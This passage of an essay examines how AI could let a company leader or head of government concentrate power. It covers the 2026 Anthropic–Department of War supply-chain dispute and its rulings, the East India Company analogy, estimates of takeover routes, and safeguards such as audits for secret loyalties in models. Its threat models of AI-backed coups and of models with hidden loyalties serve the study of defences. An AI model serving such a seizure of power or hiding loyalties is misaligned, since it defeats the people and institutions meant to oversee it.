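| Access to the best AI | Must buy it, order its use or seize it | Directs its training and can use it before release |
| Lawful force | Army, police and courts | None |
| Secrecy | Can classify projects | Can limit access inside the company |
| Who can remove the leader | Voters and legislators, or insiders in a dictatorship | The board or shareholders, unless the leader controls the votes |

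Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could formally decide alone how the company used its AI. Elon Musk's decisions about Starlink in Ukraine show that one businessman's choices can affect a war. But neither man commands police or soldiers, and their companies depend on government permits and contracts. If a president and a chief executive worked together, the president could provide armed force and government approval while the chief executive provided the AI.

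### Anthropic against the Department of War

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic tested how far each could overrule the other. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

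Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from the appeals court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. On 3 March he used a 2018 procurement law to bar Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

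Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on four of five claims | For the department, by two judges to one |
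| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the department's memorandum cited Anthropic's contacts with the press as the reason for raising the company's risk level. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security.

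The appeals court in Washington considered a different law and reached a different result. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as the 2018 act uses the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the act did not require a bad motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the act for threats such as foreign sabotage. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

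The government could therefore drop Anthropic and make its contractors stop using Claude in their work for the department, but it did not obtain a version of Claude without the restrictions. A few people at Anthropic kept control over what their model would do, though not over what the American military did with AI. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks, which it said included similar limits.

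Neither court decided whether a government could force a developer to retrain its model. A president might try to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct some private production, but it is unclear whether the act covers forced retraining. In a war or an emergency, a government might also take the model before arguing in court that it had the right to.

The Washington ruling could weaken one protection against coups. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, which would give machines some equivalent of a soldier's conscience. Under the ruling, the department may treat these trained refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier. Department officials could still accept rules against obeying illegal orders, since they demanded only lawful uses.

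### The East India Company

A company has ruled a large territory before. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters allowed it to raise troops and make war. The Mughal Empire weakened in the eighteenth century, and in 1757 the company's commander, Robert Clive, took about 3,000 men to Plassey and defeated the ruler of Bengal, whose army was many times larger. Clive won mostly because he had made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders.

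In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more soldiers and further conquests. By the early nineteenth century its army had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. The company's 24 directors in London were formally in charge, but a letter took about six months to reach India, so men such as Clive made war without waiting for instructions. The company also could not have governed without Indian soldiers, bankers and allied princes.

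The British state took over the East India Company's rule in India in stages. After a famine in Bengal and years of overspending, the company had to ask the government for a loan in 1772, and Parliament attached conditions in the Regulating Act of 1773. In 1784 Parliament set up a Board of Control that could overrule the company's directors on political matters. It ended the company's monopoly on most Indian trade in 1813 and the rest of the company's trading business in 1833. Many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the Crown took over the government of India the next year.

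A state can subordinate a company that has its own army, as Britain did with the East India Company, but Parliament took 27 years after the Battle of Plassey to create the Board of Control. Some MPs owned shares in the company or had made fortunes in its service. An AI company would have less time and space to build up power unnoticed. Its own government can send police to most of its data centres, and its opponents at home would be far better organised than the princes of Bengal were.

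However, two causes of the East India Company's downfall might not apply to AI. Parliament was able to intervene because the company needed money, which a very profitable AI company would not. The 1857 rebellion began among soldiers the company had assumed would obey, but an army of reliably loyal machines would not rebel.

### Putting a number on it

nonplus, writing for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, divides the routes to extreme concentration by who takes control. Of the 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points. Most of the rest involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. nonplus thinks companies acting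 alone are less dangerous because their own government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them.

These figures rest on nonplus's personal estimates, and small changes in those estimates could alter the figures a great deal. In an invented example, a company must overcome three obstacles, with estimated chances of 50, 40 and 40 per cent. Its chance of overcoming all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8 per cent. If each estimate is 10 points too low, the true chance is 15 per cent, and if each is 10 points too high, it is under 4 per cent. Few people could be confident that their estimates of such things were within 10 points.

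The figures are also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and obeying its controllers. If the chance of both were 60 per cent, these routes would contribute about 14 percentage points (0.60 × 0.23) to the overall risk. Lesser influence, over treaties and wars, could be much more likely. The order of the routes is more useful than the numbers. It matches Amodei's ranking and what happened to Anthropic and the East India Company, since each faced a state with means that the company lacked.

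### What could hold a small group back

Courts can protect a company from its government, as Judge Lin's ruling did, but they are slow. She issued a temporary order within a month of the break, but Anthropic waited six months for her full decision, which could be a long time if AI was improving quickly. Courts also rely on officials to carry out their rulings, so a leader with an automated civil service has less reason to fear them.

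Legislatures control budgets and can compel testimony, but they have to understand what they are told. On 1 December 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires*, the Republican chairman of one committee was worried afterwards about Huang's understanding of the threat from China, and a senior Democrat raised questions about Nvidia's compliance with export rules. David Rothkopf, a commentator and former Clinton administration official, doubts that such scrutiny alone will do much to curb technology executives, though one interview is too little evidence to prove him right.

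Employees have sometimes forced AI companies to change course. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google chose not to renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In that case, however, the employees used their power to restore a leader and defeat the board that was supposed to supervise him. Employees' leverage also depends on the company needing them, and at Anthropic, Claude already leads about a quarter of research and development work.

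Competition between AI companies makes exclusive access harder to keep, since a rival can offer a similar model to the legislature, the courts or a foreign state. But it also makes a company's refusal of a dangerous request less effective, because its government can go to a more willing supplier.

Outside auditors might detect secret loyalties or hidden capabilities before a model reached an army. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the model, its training data and its training code. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working inside the company. For now, evaluators generally see only what the company allows them to see, and Anthropic has also limited what the evaluator METR could publish.

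Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because a leader may never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. A government could enforce that last rule by requiring several officials in separate institutions to approve large deployments. This requirement would constrain a leader much as the need for willing soldiers does now, but someone would have to design and defend it.

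### Wider access and misuse

The most direct remedy for exclusive access is to give more people the AI, but that makes some kinds of harm more likely. Suppose a model can help design a dangerous virus, and each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of misusing it or losing it to a thief. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 10 per cent with 10 independent holders and about 63 per cent with 100. But a single holder who misused the model would face nobody with comparable AI.

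Some AI abilities are safer to share than others. An opposition party in Norland could use a strong AI adviser to examine the president's plans without access to virus designs or tools for attacking power grids. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing the most capable systems with several independent parties rather than releasing them to everyone. Hadshar similarly favours ensuring that several branches of government have the best AI, according to Qureshi. Sharing the systems among ten well-guarded institutions would make corruption much harder than if only one had them, and monitoring much easier than if a million users did.

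Someone would still have to choose the institutions. Anthropic drew up its own list of partners for Claude Mythos Preview. If Norland's president drew up such a list, she could leave out the opposition.
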